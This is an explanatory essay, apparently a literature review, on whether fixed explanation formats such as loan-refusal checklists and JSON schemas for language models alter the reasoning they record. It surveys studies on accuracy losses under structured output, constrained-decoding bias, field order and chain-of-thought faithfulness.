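# Does Requiring Explanations in a Fixed Format Change the Reasoning Being Explained?

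## The question and the terms it needs

Many decisions must be explained in a fixed format, which is a required structure for an answer or explanation. Lenders tick reasons on a notice of refusal, doctors fill in the headed sections of a chart, and officials write out their grounds on standard forms. Software developers now often require language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, to return an answer and the reasons for it in named fields. An answer or explanation with no required structure is called free text. People adopt fixed formats mostly because they make explanations easier to read, compare and process. Whether these formats also change the reasoning they are supposed to record is disputed.

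Suppose a loan officer must tick one of five reasons on a form whenever she turns an applicant down: insufficient income, excessive obligations, length of employment, limited credit experience or insufficient collateral. The form has no box for any other reason. Her current applicant is a roofer who earns well from April to October and very little in winter.

Does the form change whom she refuses? When she refuses someone, is the box she ticked her actual reason? These questions are separate, though easily confused, and every combination of answers is possible.

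| | The ticked reason is the real one | The ticked reason is not the real one |
|---|---|---|
| **The form leaves the decision as it was** | She would have refused the roofer over his debts anyway, and ticks "excessive obligations". | She would have refused him anyway because she distrusts seasonal work, and ticks "insufficient income". |
| **The form changes the decision** | She was about to approve him, adds up his debts because the form lists them, and refuses him over them. | She distrusts seasonal work but would have approved him for want of a respectable ground. "Limited credit experience" gives her one, and she refuses. |

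All four cases produce the same record, a refusal form with a ticked box. In another case, the officer wants to refuse but finds that no box fits and approves the loan, so an auditor who reads only the refusal forms will never see that applicant. To find out whether the form changes decisions, the bank has to compare similar applicants with and without it. A steady refusal rate would not rule out an effect, since the form might lead to one applicant being approved and another being refused. Checking whether the ticked reasons are true is a different and usually harder investigation, because the bank has to learn why the officer made the decision.

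American law has a real version of this form. CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample notices from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US financial regulator, includes a checklist of twenty-three reasons for refusing credit and a line marked "Other". One of the reasons, "temporary or irregular employment", would have fit the roofer's case. A lender that used none of the listed factors does not comply by ticking the closest one. If it considers only bank references, it must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. Lists like this one also supply the reason codes used to tell people why an automated system decided against them.

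### What a format can fix

Suppose the bank gives the roofer's file to a language model and asks for the decision in JSON, a notation that puts labeled items inside braces, such as `{"reason": "limited credit experience", "decision": "refuse"}`. The format fixes the answer's syntax, the order of its fields and, if the bank has supplied a list, the reasons the model may give. Each of these constraints could affect the decision differently.

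Syntax is the choice between JSON and prose. With OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a developer supplies a schema, which lists the fields and the type of value each may hold, and the model's output conforms to it. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* offers the same guarantee through constrained decoding, which blocks any piece of text that would break the format. Braces and quotation marks carry no information about roofers, so if syntax alone changes the verdict, it must do so indirectly, perhaps by leaving less room for working that the model would otherwise have written down. Turning on Anthropic's feature also changes the prompt, because Anthropic automatically adds an instruction describing the expected format. The nearest equivalent for the officer is typing into a screen instead of writing a letter, which probably wouldn't matter much unless the screen left her nowhere to do the sums.

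The order of the fields determines whether the reasons can influence the verdict. The officer can fill in her form in any order, and may have made up her mind before she starts. A model has to produce the fields in sequence, and developers sometimes have less control over that sequence than they think. OpenAI's models follow the order of the schema. Anthropic's write all the required fields before the optional ones, so a developer who puts an optional "reasons" field above a required "decision" field will get the decision first. In *Output order in structured outputs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a programmer wanted the model to fill in "reasoning" before "primary_categories", but it filled in "primary_categories" first. Renaming "reasoning" to "explanation" reversed the order, and the programmer wondered whether the system was sorting the labels alphabetically.

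A closed list of reasons restricts content. It is the part of the officer's form most likely to change what she looks for, since a box marked "excessive obligations" reminds her to add up the debts. It may also stop her from refusing on a ground that isn't listed, or keep that ground off the record. Similarly, OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to it. The company suggests telling the model to return an empty value or a set sentence in such cases, which serves much the same purpose as the regulator's line marked "Other".

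A rationale schema is a format that also dictates which reasons or steps must appear, and in what order. In one of OpenAI's examples, a mathematics tutor must list steps, each with an explanation and a result, before giving a final answer. Because a rationale schema fixes syntax, order and content together, it is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Similarly, a comparison between free prose and JSON with the verdict at the top changes both syntax and order, so the result alone will not show which mattered.

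### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In Sebastian Raschka's walk-through of the process, which starts from the prompt "Every effort moves you", a program converts the text into numbers, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program uses the scores to choose one. The program then adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the result. Each token the model writes therefore becomes part of the input for all later tokens.

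This is why field order could matter. If the model must write the verdict first, its chance of refusing the roofer is $P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{file})$, and the reasons come too late to alter it. If it must write the reasons first, the chance is

$$\sum_r P(r \mid \text{file}) \; P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{file}, r)$$

where $r$ runs over all the reasons it might write. In a single consistent probability distribution these two quantities would be equal. A language model offers no such guarantee, because it makes each prediction from a different stretch of text and nothing in the procedure forces the predictions to agree. They might still agree closely in practice.

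According to lecture notes from Calvin University, one limitation of writing one word at a time is that the model cannot plan the ending before it writes the beginning. The model does produce the words in that order, but the notes may be wrong about planning, because the model's computation could already favour a refusal while it is producing the first word of a reason. Anthropic (2025) asked whether its own Claude models only predict the next word or sometimes plan ahead.

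Chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. A developer can get it from an ordinary model by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why this text can be part of the model's computation. In the Transformer, the design underlying nearly all the leading models, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and a result computed in a high layer can return to a lower one only as written text. Once written, the text enters at the bottom layer and the model can build on it. A calculation with enough successive steps therefore has to pass through the text, much as a person doing long multiplication has to use paper. Korbak and colleagues call this use of the text working memory.

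The argument applies to hard tasks. On an easy task, the model may reach its answer within its layers and still write out steps. Refusing a roofer with heavy debts could well be such a task. Even on a hard task, some of the relevant reasoning may never appear in the text.

Reasoning models, which include most of the current leading models, have a thinking phase, a separate stretch of chain of thought before the answer that the user receives. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* describes Claude using this phase to restate the problem, try approaches and abandon those that fail. Users never see the raw text, only a summary written by a different model or nothing at all. Developers cannot turn the phase off on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, though the model may skip it for simple requests. OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra does not accept a reasoning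 effort of "none".

Claude writes the JSON in its answer, after any thinking, so it may already have decided to refuse before it writes a "reasons" field, even if that field is at the top of the JSON. Developers also can't easily use such a field to see the thinking itself. Anthropic cautions that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead the model to refuse the request, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

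### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc explanations

A small diagram, which follows Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, helps to keep the possibilities apart.

```
prompt ────► reasoning ────► answer
   │                            ▲
   └──────── direct path ───────┘
```

An arrow means that a change at its tail can produce a change at its head. For the loan officer, the prompt is the application file, the reasoning is whatever she works out and writes down while completing the form, and the answer is her decision. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) changes one thing at a time to separate two paths to the answer, one directly from the prompt and one through the reasoning. If the file changes while the written reasoning stays fixed, any change in the answer must have come by the direct path. If the file stays the same but the reasoning is replaced with reasoning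 written for another file, any change in the answer must have come through the reasoning. Both paths can affect the answer at once. For models with a thinking phase, *Correlation or Causation* (2025) adds the thinking as a further variable, which allows for cases where hidden thinking produces the answer and the visible reasoning contributes nothing.

A faithful explanation states what produced the decision. In terms of the diagram, it names whatever in the prompt affected the answer, by any route. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either property without the other. Their example is an extra component that learns from human-written explanations and generates text to accompany a model's decisions. The text will tend to be plausible, but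 nothing guarantees that it matches anything the model did. They add that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. A manager who reads the officer's forms and finds them sensible has checked only their plausibility.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary by task or model.

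A post-hoc explanation is written after the decision has been made and plays no part in reaching it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for the answer the model had already settled on. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a chain of thought does not cause the answer just because it comes first.

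Researchers disagree about whether a post-hoc explanation can be faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) rules it out by definition and treats post-hoc reasoning as one of two main sources of unfaithfulness. Lanham and colleagues allow for it, and also for reasoning that shaped the answer but misreports how. Their usage fits the loan officer better, because if she turned the roofer down at nine o'clock over existing debts and ticked "excessive obligations" at noon, the tick is true even though it had no influence on the decision.

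Jia and colleagues have a stricter standard, because they want a chain of thought that somebody monitoring the model can rely on. Writing $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain of thought and $A$ for the answer, they require three things:

- **Sufficiency:** $H(A \mid C)$ is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer remains once one has read the reasoning.
- **Completeness:** $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning that the prompt tells a person who has the reasoning almost nothing more about the answer.
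- **Necessity:** $A$ depends causally on $C$, so that altering the reasoning can alter the answer.

The officer's form automatically passes the tests of sufficiency and completeness, whether the tick is true or false. Only refused applicants get a form, so any tick reveals the verdict and $H(A \mid C)$ is zero. $I(P; A \mid C)$ can't be larger than $H(A \mid C)$, so it is also zero. Necessity is more demanding. Jia and colleagues note that nobody can establish it from a finished transcript, because someone has to alter the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. But necessity concerns influence, so even the true tick at noon would fail the test. To expose a false "insufficient income", the bank would have to give the officer the same roofer's file with a higher income. If she still refuses him, income was not the reason, or not the only one.

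Faithful reasoning is not necessarily good reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes a test in which a model receives working that contains a mistake. The model can follow the mistake to a wrong answer, or ignore the working and give the right one. Users probably want the right answer, but the working is then unfaithful because the model didn't use it to reach that answer.

### Four views

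One view is that a required format makes reasoning worse, because meeting the requirement uses up effort or space that the problem needed. Another is that the format is harmless if the model has room to think before it fills in the fields. A more sceptical view is that the decision is already made when the explanation begins, so the format affects only the account of it. The most hopeful view comes from law and administration, where defenders of a reason-giving requirement, a legal or organisational duty to state reasons, argue that an officer who knows she will have to justify a refusal examines the file more carefully before refusing.

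## The view that a required format makes reasoning worse

The evidence for this view comes mainly from experiments in which a language model answers the same questions both in free text and in a required format. The format tax is the number of percentage points by which its accuracy is lower in the required format. Measured differences range from zero to more than fifty points, and researchers disagree about the cause.

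### The first measurements

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that started most of this work. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, three reasoning tasks: solving arithmetic word problems from GSM8K, a standard test; joining the last letters of a series of words; and tracking objects through a series of swaps. The models answered in free text and under three other conditions, listed here from strictest to loosest: the provider's JSON mode, which guaranteed valid JSON; a prompt that asked for a format without enforcing it; and a free-text answer that the model then converted to the format. Another language model extracted the final answer from each response, so that correct answers would not be marked wrong for untidy formatting.

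Models usually scored lower when the format requirements were stricter. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B got 75.1% right in free text, 64.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.9% when the prompt also prescribed the fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0%, 74.7% and 49.3% under the same three conditions. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score barely fell. When the models answered first and converted their answers to the required format afterwards, most of them did about as well as in free text.

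Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on these problems, but about 60% of its JSON answers could not be parsed, so much of the drop may come from invalid JSON rather than wrong arithmetic. Parsing errors don't explain Llama 3 8B's drop on the last-letter task, where it scored 38 points lower in JSON than in free text even though only 0.15% of its JSON answers were unreadable. GPT-3.5 Turbo did poorly in JSON mode on that task because it put the answer before the reasoning in every response.

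On classification tasks, by contrast, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better in JSON mode when choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, and JSON mode was competitive with free text on the others. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by narrowing the possible answers. The decision about the roofer falls between classification and reasoning tasks, since the verdict is a choice between two labels but may depend on arithmetic.

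These models are very old. In the same study, the newer GPT-4o mini's score fell only about three points on GSM8K when OpenAI's system enforced a full schema (94.6% to 91.7%), and rose three points on the last-letter task.

### How constrained decoding biases the text

One suspect is constrained decoding itself. At each step it blocks every token after which no valid text would be possible, then rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to one. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, write the rule roughly as follows:

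$$Q_{\text{mask}}(w_i \mid w_{<i}) = \frac{P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\; V(w_{<i}, w_i)}{\sum_{w'} P(w' \mid w_{<i})\; V(w_{<i}, w')}$$

Here $P$ is the model's own probability for the next token, $w_{<i}$ is the text so far, and $V$ is 1 if some valid ending still exists after the new token and 0 if none does. The weakness of $V$ is that a token that almost always leads to valid text gets the same value as one that hardly ever does.

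Suppose the first token is either *a* or *b*, each with probability 0.5. Without any constraint, the model would go on to complete a valid text with probability 0.1 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*. Valid endings exist in both cases, so constrained decoding blocks neither token and the output starts with *a* half the time. But valid texts starting with *a* make up only $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ of everything the model would write, and valid texts starting with *b* make up $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. If one let the model write freely and threw away the invalid texts, the share starting with *a* would be

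$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.45} = 0.1$$

So masking token by token produces *a* five times as often as the model's own distribution over valid texts would.

To remove the bias, the program would have to replace $V$ with the probability that the model's continuation will be valid, which Park and colleagues call expected future grammaticality. Computing this exactly is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Their algorithm instead samples repeatedly and lowers its estimate for a path whenever most continuations from it turn out to be invalid. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the constraint on and rewards it for the complete output.

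The effect can be large. Park and colleagues asked the model Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, which forced it to write 00000. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%.

The same thing could happen to the roofer. Suppose the schema allows only the five reasons on the loan officer's form, and the model starts to write "length of the winter gap in his earnings". After "length of", the schema permits only "employment", so the file gives length of employment as the problem, even if he has been roofing for twenty years. If the verdict comes later in the output, the model will condition on that reason too.

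### The request and the constraint

A developer who wants JSON usually describes the format in the prompt and has the decoder enforce it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested which of these makes reasoning worse. D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick had worked with Park and colleagues on the bias described above, but in the new experiment they and Lee attributed most of the decline to the prompt.

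They tested ten models using JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Six were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The other four were commercial models available only through their providers. The reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The models also took a separate writing test. The formats for the mathematics problems had a place for reasoning before the answer, so the models could work through each problem first.

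The table shows results on the reasoning tasks with the thinking phase switched off. Each change is an average over tasks, formats and several versions of the prompt.

| Model | Accuracy in free text (%) | Change with the format requested (points) | Change with the format requested and enforced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
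| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the cleanest comparison, Lee and colleagues used a prompt containing both a description of the format and examples, and changed only the decoder. Among the open models, requesting the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of open model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present when the format was only requested.

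Enforcing the format raised the share of correctly formatted responses from 56% to 92%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. But on the mathematics problems in JSON, requesting the format lowered the open models' accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 4.3. JSON is the format developers are most likely to enforce, so enforcement may matter more in practice than the overall drop of 1.6 points suggests.

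Scoring errors can also account for part of the measured loss. Lee and colleagues first used a program to check the mathematics answers against the correct ones, and found an average loss of 10.1 points. They then found that the program was missing correct answers wrapped in unfamiliar markup. When a language model judged the answers instead, the average loss fell to 6.6 points.

#### Shorter answers

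A model might do worse at mathematics when asked for JSON because it writes less. Lee and colleagues compared roughly 110,000 pairs of responses to the same question, and in 71% of them the structured response was shorter. The median difference was 162 tokens. If the model needs written steps to carry intermediate results, as Korbak and colleagues argue, a response 162 tokens shorter could easily leave out some of the working.

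Changes in response length may help explain the errors. Answers that had been right in free text became wrong least often when the format barely changed the length of the response, and more than 40% of the time when it changed the length most. But responses that became much longer also often went wrong, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Something else, such as the difficulty of the question, could also have caused both the change in length and the errors.

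Overall, about a quarter of the answers that were right in free text became wrong when the prompt requested a format. The net loss was only four points, so many wrong answers must also have become right. Some of these changes are due to chance, because Lee and colleagues took one sample per question at a setting that leaves randomness in the output. A model asked twice in free text would also change some of its answers. A bank that ran the same comparison on loan files would have to repeat each condition several times to learn how many applicants were refused because of the format.

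#### Getting the accuracy back

Lee and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the model answered in free text with no mention of a format, and a second call converted the answer to the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In the second, they kept the format request but turned on the thinking phase. This improved accuracy in 43 combinations and worsened it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points.

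The second remedy worked even though the prompt still contained the format request, so the request seems to affect the visible answer much more than the thinking. The amount of thinking on a question was similar with and without a required format, and at most about 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned formatting.

"Recovery" may not be quite the right word. On the science questions, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3.1 32B scored seven or eight points higher after a second pass than in plain free text, but removing the harm done by a required format should only bring a model back to its free-text score. The second pass may also have given the models a chance to correct themselves, or made their answers easier to score.

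The loss of quality in writing tasks was harder to reverse. When Qwen3 8B had to write in LaTeX, its quality score fell from 51.5 to 37.8, and removing the markup before judging the prose still left a ten-point drop. A second pass recovered about half the loss. Across the models tested, thinking did not close the gap and sometimes widened it.

#### Models that hardly pay

Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did no worse on average when the prompt requested a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast improved on the logic puzzles, apparently because the required structure led them to work through the clues more reliably. A fixed format therefore doesn't necessarily make reasoning worse. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models' resistance came from training on structured output, other training or scale, because the companies keep the details of these models private.

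The resistance can also be specific to one format. When the decoder enforced XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics dropped by 59 points, and it wrote things like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. This did not happen with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that the model's training on structured output had focused on JSON.

The study's largest open model with a stated size had 32 billion parameters, its four commercial models came from three companies, and its schemas were simple. It therefore supports a fairly strong claim about small open models used without a thinking mode, but a much weaker one about anything else.

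### What a strict grammar rules out

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that a strict enough format must limit what a model can work out. If a grammar permits only a finite list of outputs, such as "approve" and "refuse", the model has to reach its verdict in a fixed number of steps, however long the loan file is.

Each step sends the text through a fixed number of layers. Earlier work had shown that this kind of computation belongs to $TC^0$, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. As the input grows, these circuits may get wider, but their longest chain of operations stays the same length. Each gate only checks whether enough of its inputs are switched on. Since the grammar allows only a fixed number of steps, Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the whole process stays inside $TC^0$.

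Their example of a problem that probably lies outside $TC^0$ is deciding whether one can get from point $s$ to point $t$ in a network of one-way links. It is among the hardest problems in $NL$, which is roughly the class of problems that a machine can solve by guessing, with very little memory. If a model restricted to "yes" or "no" could solve it for networks of every size, $TC^0$ and $NL$ would be the same class, which most theorists think is false.

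Letting the model write first removes the limit. Banerjee and colleagues replace the grammar $G$ with

$$G_a \rightarrow R\,G$$

where $R$ is a stretch of reasoning and $G$ is the original answer format. A model with suitable weights can then use the reasoning as a work tape and write down the state of the computation after each step. It can simulate any program whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, and the final answer still fits the original format.

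The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, arithmetic precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and a finite set of permitted outputs. The conclusion about route-finding also needs $TC^0 \neq NL$. A schema with an unrestricted text field has infinitely many possible outputs, so the result doesn't cover formats like the ones Lee and colleagues used for mathematics. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether it can be extended to such schemas. The result also doesn't cover a model that thinks before the constraint begins, and it concerns inputs of unlimited length, whereas the roofer's file is probably a few pages. The theorem is a good reason not to ask for a bare verdict on a hard case, but a bank can't use it to estimate how many ordinary cases will go wrong.

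Their experiments agree with the proof. They tested nine models on word problems that used symbols in place of numbers. Without written reasoning, the models averaged 27.0% in free text and 28.3% under a strict grammar, so the grammar alone did not lower their scores. With written reasoning and no grammar, they averaged 31.6%. The CRANE method, which lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between markers around a formula, averaged 36.7%. The harm from a strict grammar came mostly from preventing written reasoning.

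On a second task, translating English arguments into formal logic, all three models tested did better with a grammar that allowed reasoning inside comments than with free text that included written reasoning. Depending on the model, the logic software could read 77% to 88% of the outputs written under the grammar, compared with 54% to 71% of those written without it.

### Small models and base models

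Some of the worst losses occur in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on simple tasks such as arithmetic and object tracking. Replacing a request for JSON in the prompt with an enforced schema that held only the answer raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

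A program that only checks whether the output is valid would show a big improvement there. The difference was much smaller for software that has to use the output, because many correct answers to the plain request came in unusable JSON. The scores were 12.0% and 11.0% when only answers that were both correct and usable were counted.

Ray's calendar test removes that complication. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries, and its output was valid every time, whether or not the decoder enforced the schema. Enforcement reduced the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, a request for 30 minutes became an entry for 180 minutes. Because the required fields were the same in both conditions, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that enforcement hardly matters. But it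 comes from one very small model on one task, and another of Ray's models, SmolLM2, became more accurate under enforcement on the main set of tasks. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes such losses to the general burden of complying with a format, which would affect models with little spare capacity most.

A model's training may matter as well as its size. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, tested eleven open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, comparing base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which have been further trained to follow requests. On questions about a passage, every instruction-tuned model did worse when it had to answer in JSON, losing 2 to 11 points. Classification scores changed less, with a few exceptions.

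Schall and de Melo's results for base models are more mixed than their conclusion that constraints often help. On the passage questions, the base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral improved while those of DeepSeek, DeepSeek-Coder and OLMo got worse, OLMo by 34 points. They also counted a response as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in it. A rambling free-text answer has more chances to contain the phrase than a short JSON field, so the test probably favors free text.

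### Tests since mid-2026

Newer work has made the size of the tax look more dependent on how one measures it. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, published in October, prove that under certain conditions enforcing a format cannot lower accuracy. Suppose the prompt and the written reasoning stay the same, and the correct answer $Y^*$ fits the format. Then

$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \;\geq\; P(Y^*)$$

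where $Z_t$ is the probability that the model gives to all the permitted tokens at step $t$ on the way to the correct answer. Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by them can only raise the probability.

This result and the bias that Park and colleagues described are both correct, though they seem to conflict. In the example with *a* and *b*, suppose the right answer is the only valid text beginning with *b*. The model produces it with probability 0.45 in free text and 0.5 with masking. Discarding the invalid texts and keeping the model's own proportions would raise that to 0.9. Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with free text and count every badly formatted answer as wrong, while Park and colleagues compare it with an ideal that no practical decoder reaches. The theorem also applies only when the reasoning is fixed, so it doesn't cover formats that change the reasoning itself.

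In their experiments on eleven open models, enforcing the format gave scores as good as or better than not enforcing it under the same prompt. Many of the gains came from correcting the format. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K because, without enforcement, it almost never produced JSON that the scoring accepted. The scoring rejected even valid JSON if the model had wrapped it in the markers used to display code.

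Models still usually did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely and then gave the answer in JSON, even with format enforcement in both cases. On the last-letter task, the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, scored 9.8% when reasoning inside JSON and 65.2% when reasoning freely first. The much larger Qwen3.5 27B scored 93.3% and 95.7%. Nguyen and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that the difference comes mainly from the prompt and the output structure it specifies.

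A November study, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that asking for JSON barely lowered scores on 200 GSM8K problems, while enforcing a grammar lowered them by 1.2 points on Qwen3 8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and colleagues had found that enforcing JSON *raised* the score of the closely related Llama 3 8B by about 30 points on problems from the same collection. Differences in scoring could explain much of this, because enforcement can't raise scores by preventing broken JSON if a study already accepts right answers in broken JSON. The models, prompts and decoding software also varied. For now, developers have to test their exact model and software to find out how much enforcement affects accuracy.

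Some tests on more recent commercial models show little or no loss of accuracy. *Prove What You Can* (2026) tested models including Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on logic problems, using a detailed schema that began each part with a free-text reasoning field. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary chain of thought on one set of problems and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. The chain-of-thought condition also had two required fields, so the comparison is between a detailed format and a simple one and doesn't measure the effect of having a format at all.

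Results are much more mixed for tool use, where a model chooses an action for other software to carry out. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (2026) compared instructions in ordinary language with structured ones on 14 models. GPT-5 did about equally well with both, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did 33.7 points better with structure. With structure, a version of Claude Sonnet scored only 18.8% and two other models scored zero, mostly because they failed to produce valid JSON.

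A format can also change answers without making them less accurate. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) measured how surprising models' answers were, in bits. Requiring JSON lowered the average by 0.22 bits, making answers more predictable, whereas requiring only square brackets around the answer raised it by 0.13. Only six of the 44 models showed a significant change individually, but they included GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In lending, a shift toward the most common answer could matter for applicants with unusual earnings, who may need a different one, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

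None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest and most consistent losses come from small models with the thinking phase switched off, and developers can't switch it off in Fable 5.2 or Astra.

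## The view that a format is harmless when a model has room to think

If the losses are concentrated in small models that can't think before answering, the format may be harmless. Accuracy may instead fall because the model is weak, because the problem is at the edge of what it can do, or because the experiment changed more than the format. Kurt raised the last objection in *Say What You Mean*, a 2024 reply to Tam and colleagues, pointing out that one of their JSON prompts never mentioned JSON. After rewriting the prompts, Kurt reported slightly better scores with structure than without it, though Kurt's employer, dottxt, sells a tool for producing structured output.

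### Asking for the same content in prose

In *Capacity, Not Format*, published in June 2026, Hengxin Fan tried to make the comparison fairer. The ordinary chain-of-thought prompt was 82 characters long and told the model to think step by step and then give a number. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and required the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list every known and unknown value, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, check each step and suggest another way to verify the result. If a model does worse with the JSON prompt, the cause may be the extra work rather than JSON.

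Fan therefore added a prompt, itself a rationale schema, that asked for the same content under headings in ordinary prose. A drop from the short prompt to the prose prompt measures the effect of the required content, and a further drop from the prose prompt to the JSON prompt measures the effect of the syntax.

The table gives average accuracy over three runs on 100 competition problems from the hardest level of MATH, a standard test.

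| Model | Short prompt (%) | Required content in prose (%) | Required content in JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

XML lowered scores about as much as JSON did. On the much easier GSM8K problems, these models and GPT-4o all scored between 87% and 97% with every prompt, and no difference was statistically significant.

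All three runs used the same small set of 100 problems, so they measure how much a model's answers vary between runs, but not how well it would do on other problems. A score of 89% on 100 problems has a margin of error of about six points either way. Haiku's 36-point loss is far too large to be chance, but the experiment could have missed a loss of a few points for Sonnet.

A bigger problem is that Sonnet's score fell by about thirty points, to 60% and 63%, when Fan later reran the full JSON prompt. Its scores with the shorter prompts stayed about the same. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the systems that serve the model, and keeps the original figures. But since the score dropped only with the longest prompt, the drop still looks like an effect of the format, at least on the system Anthropic was running by then.

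### Running out of room

Most of Haiku's loss came from Fan's cap of 2,048 tokens per response. 49% of Haiku's JSON responses hit the cap, and 45 of those 49 responses were wrong. When the scoring program couldn't read a response as JSON, it took the last number in the text, which in an unfinished solution could easily be an intermediate result. Increasing the cap to 8,192 tokens raised Haiku's score to 84.0%, less than five points below its score with the short prompt.

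Fan also examined the problems that models got right with the short prompt but wrong with the full JSON prompt. Haiku had 35 of these. Fan attributed 20 to missing reasoning and suggested that Haiku had cut its derivation short to fill in the remaining fields. But nearly all of Haiku's wrong answers had hit the cap, so the cutoff probably explains most of the missing reasoning.

GPT-4o mini's score needs a different explanation, because the model never hit the cap and four times as much room raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan hypothesizes that a model has a limited capacity for each token it writes, and that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and field names leaves less of it for the mathematics. This fits the scores, but testing it properly would require looking inside these models, which are closed.

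Both models scored lower as the schema grew. GPT-4o mini scored 58.3% with one field for reasoning and one for the answer, about the same as with the short prompt, but 47.1% with a list of steps and 36.3% with the full schema. Haiku scored 90.3%, 86.0% and 55.3% on the same three schemas, which is consistent with Lee and colleagues, who found no loss for Haiku 4.5 with a simple schema. A bank that wants a reason and a decision is therefore asking for something much easier than Fan's full schema.

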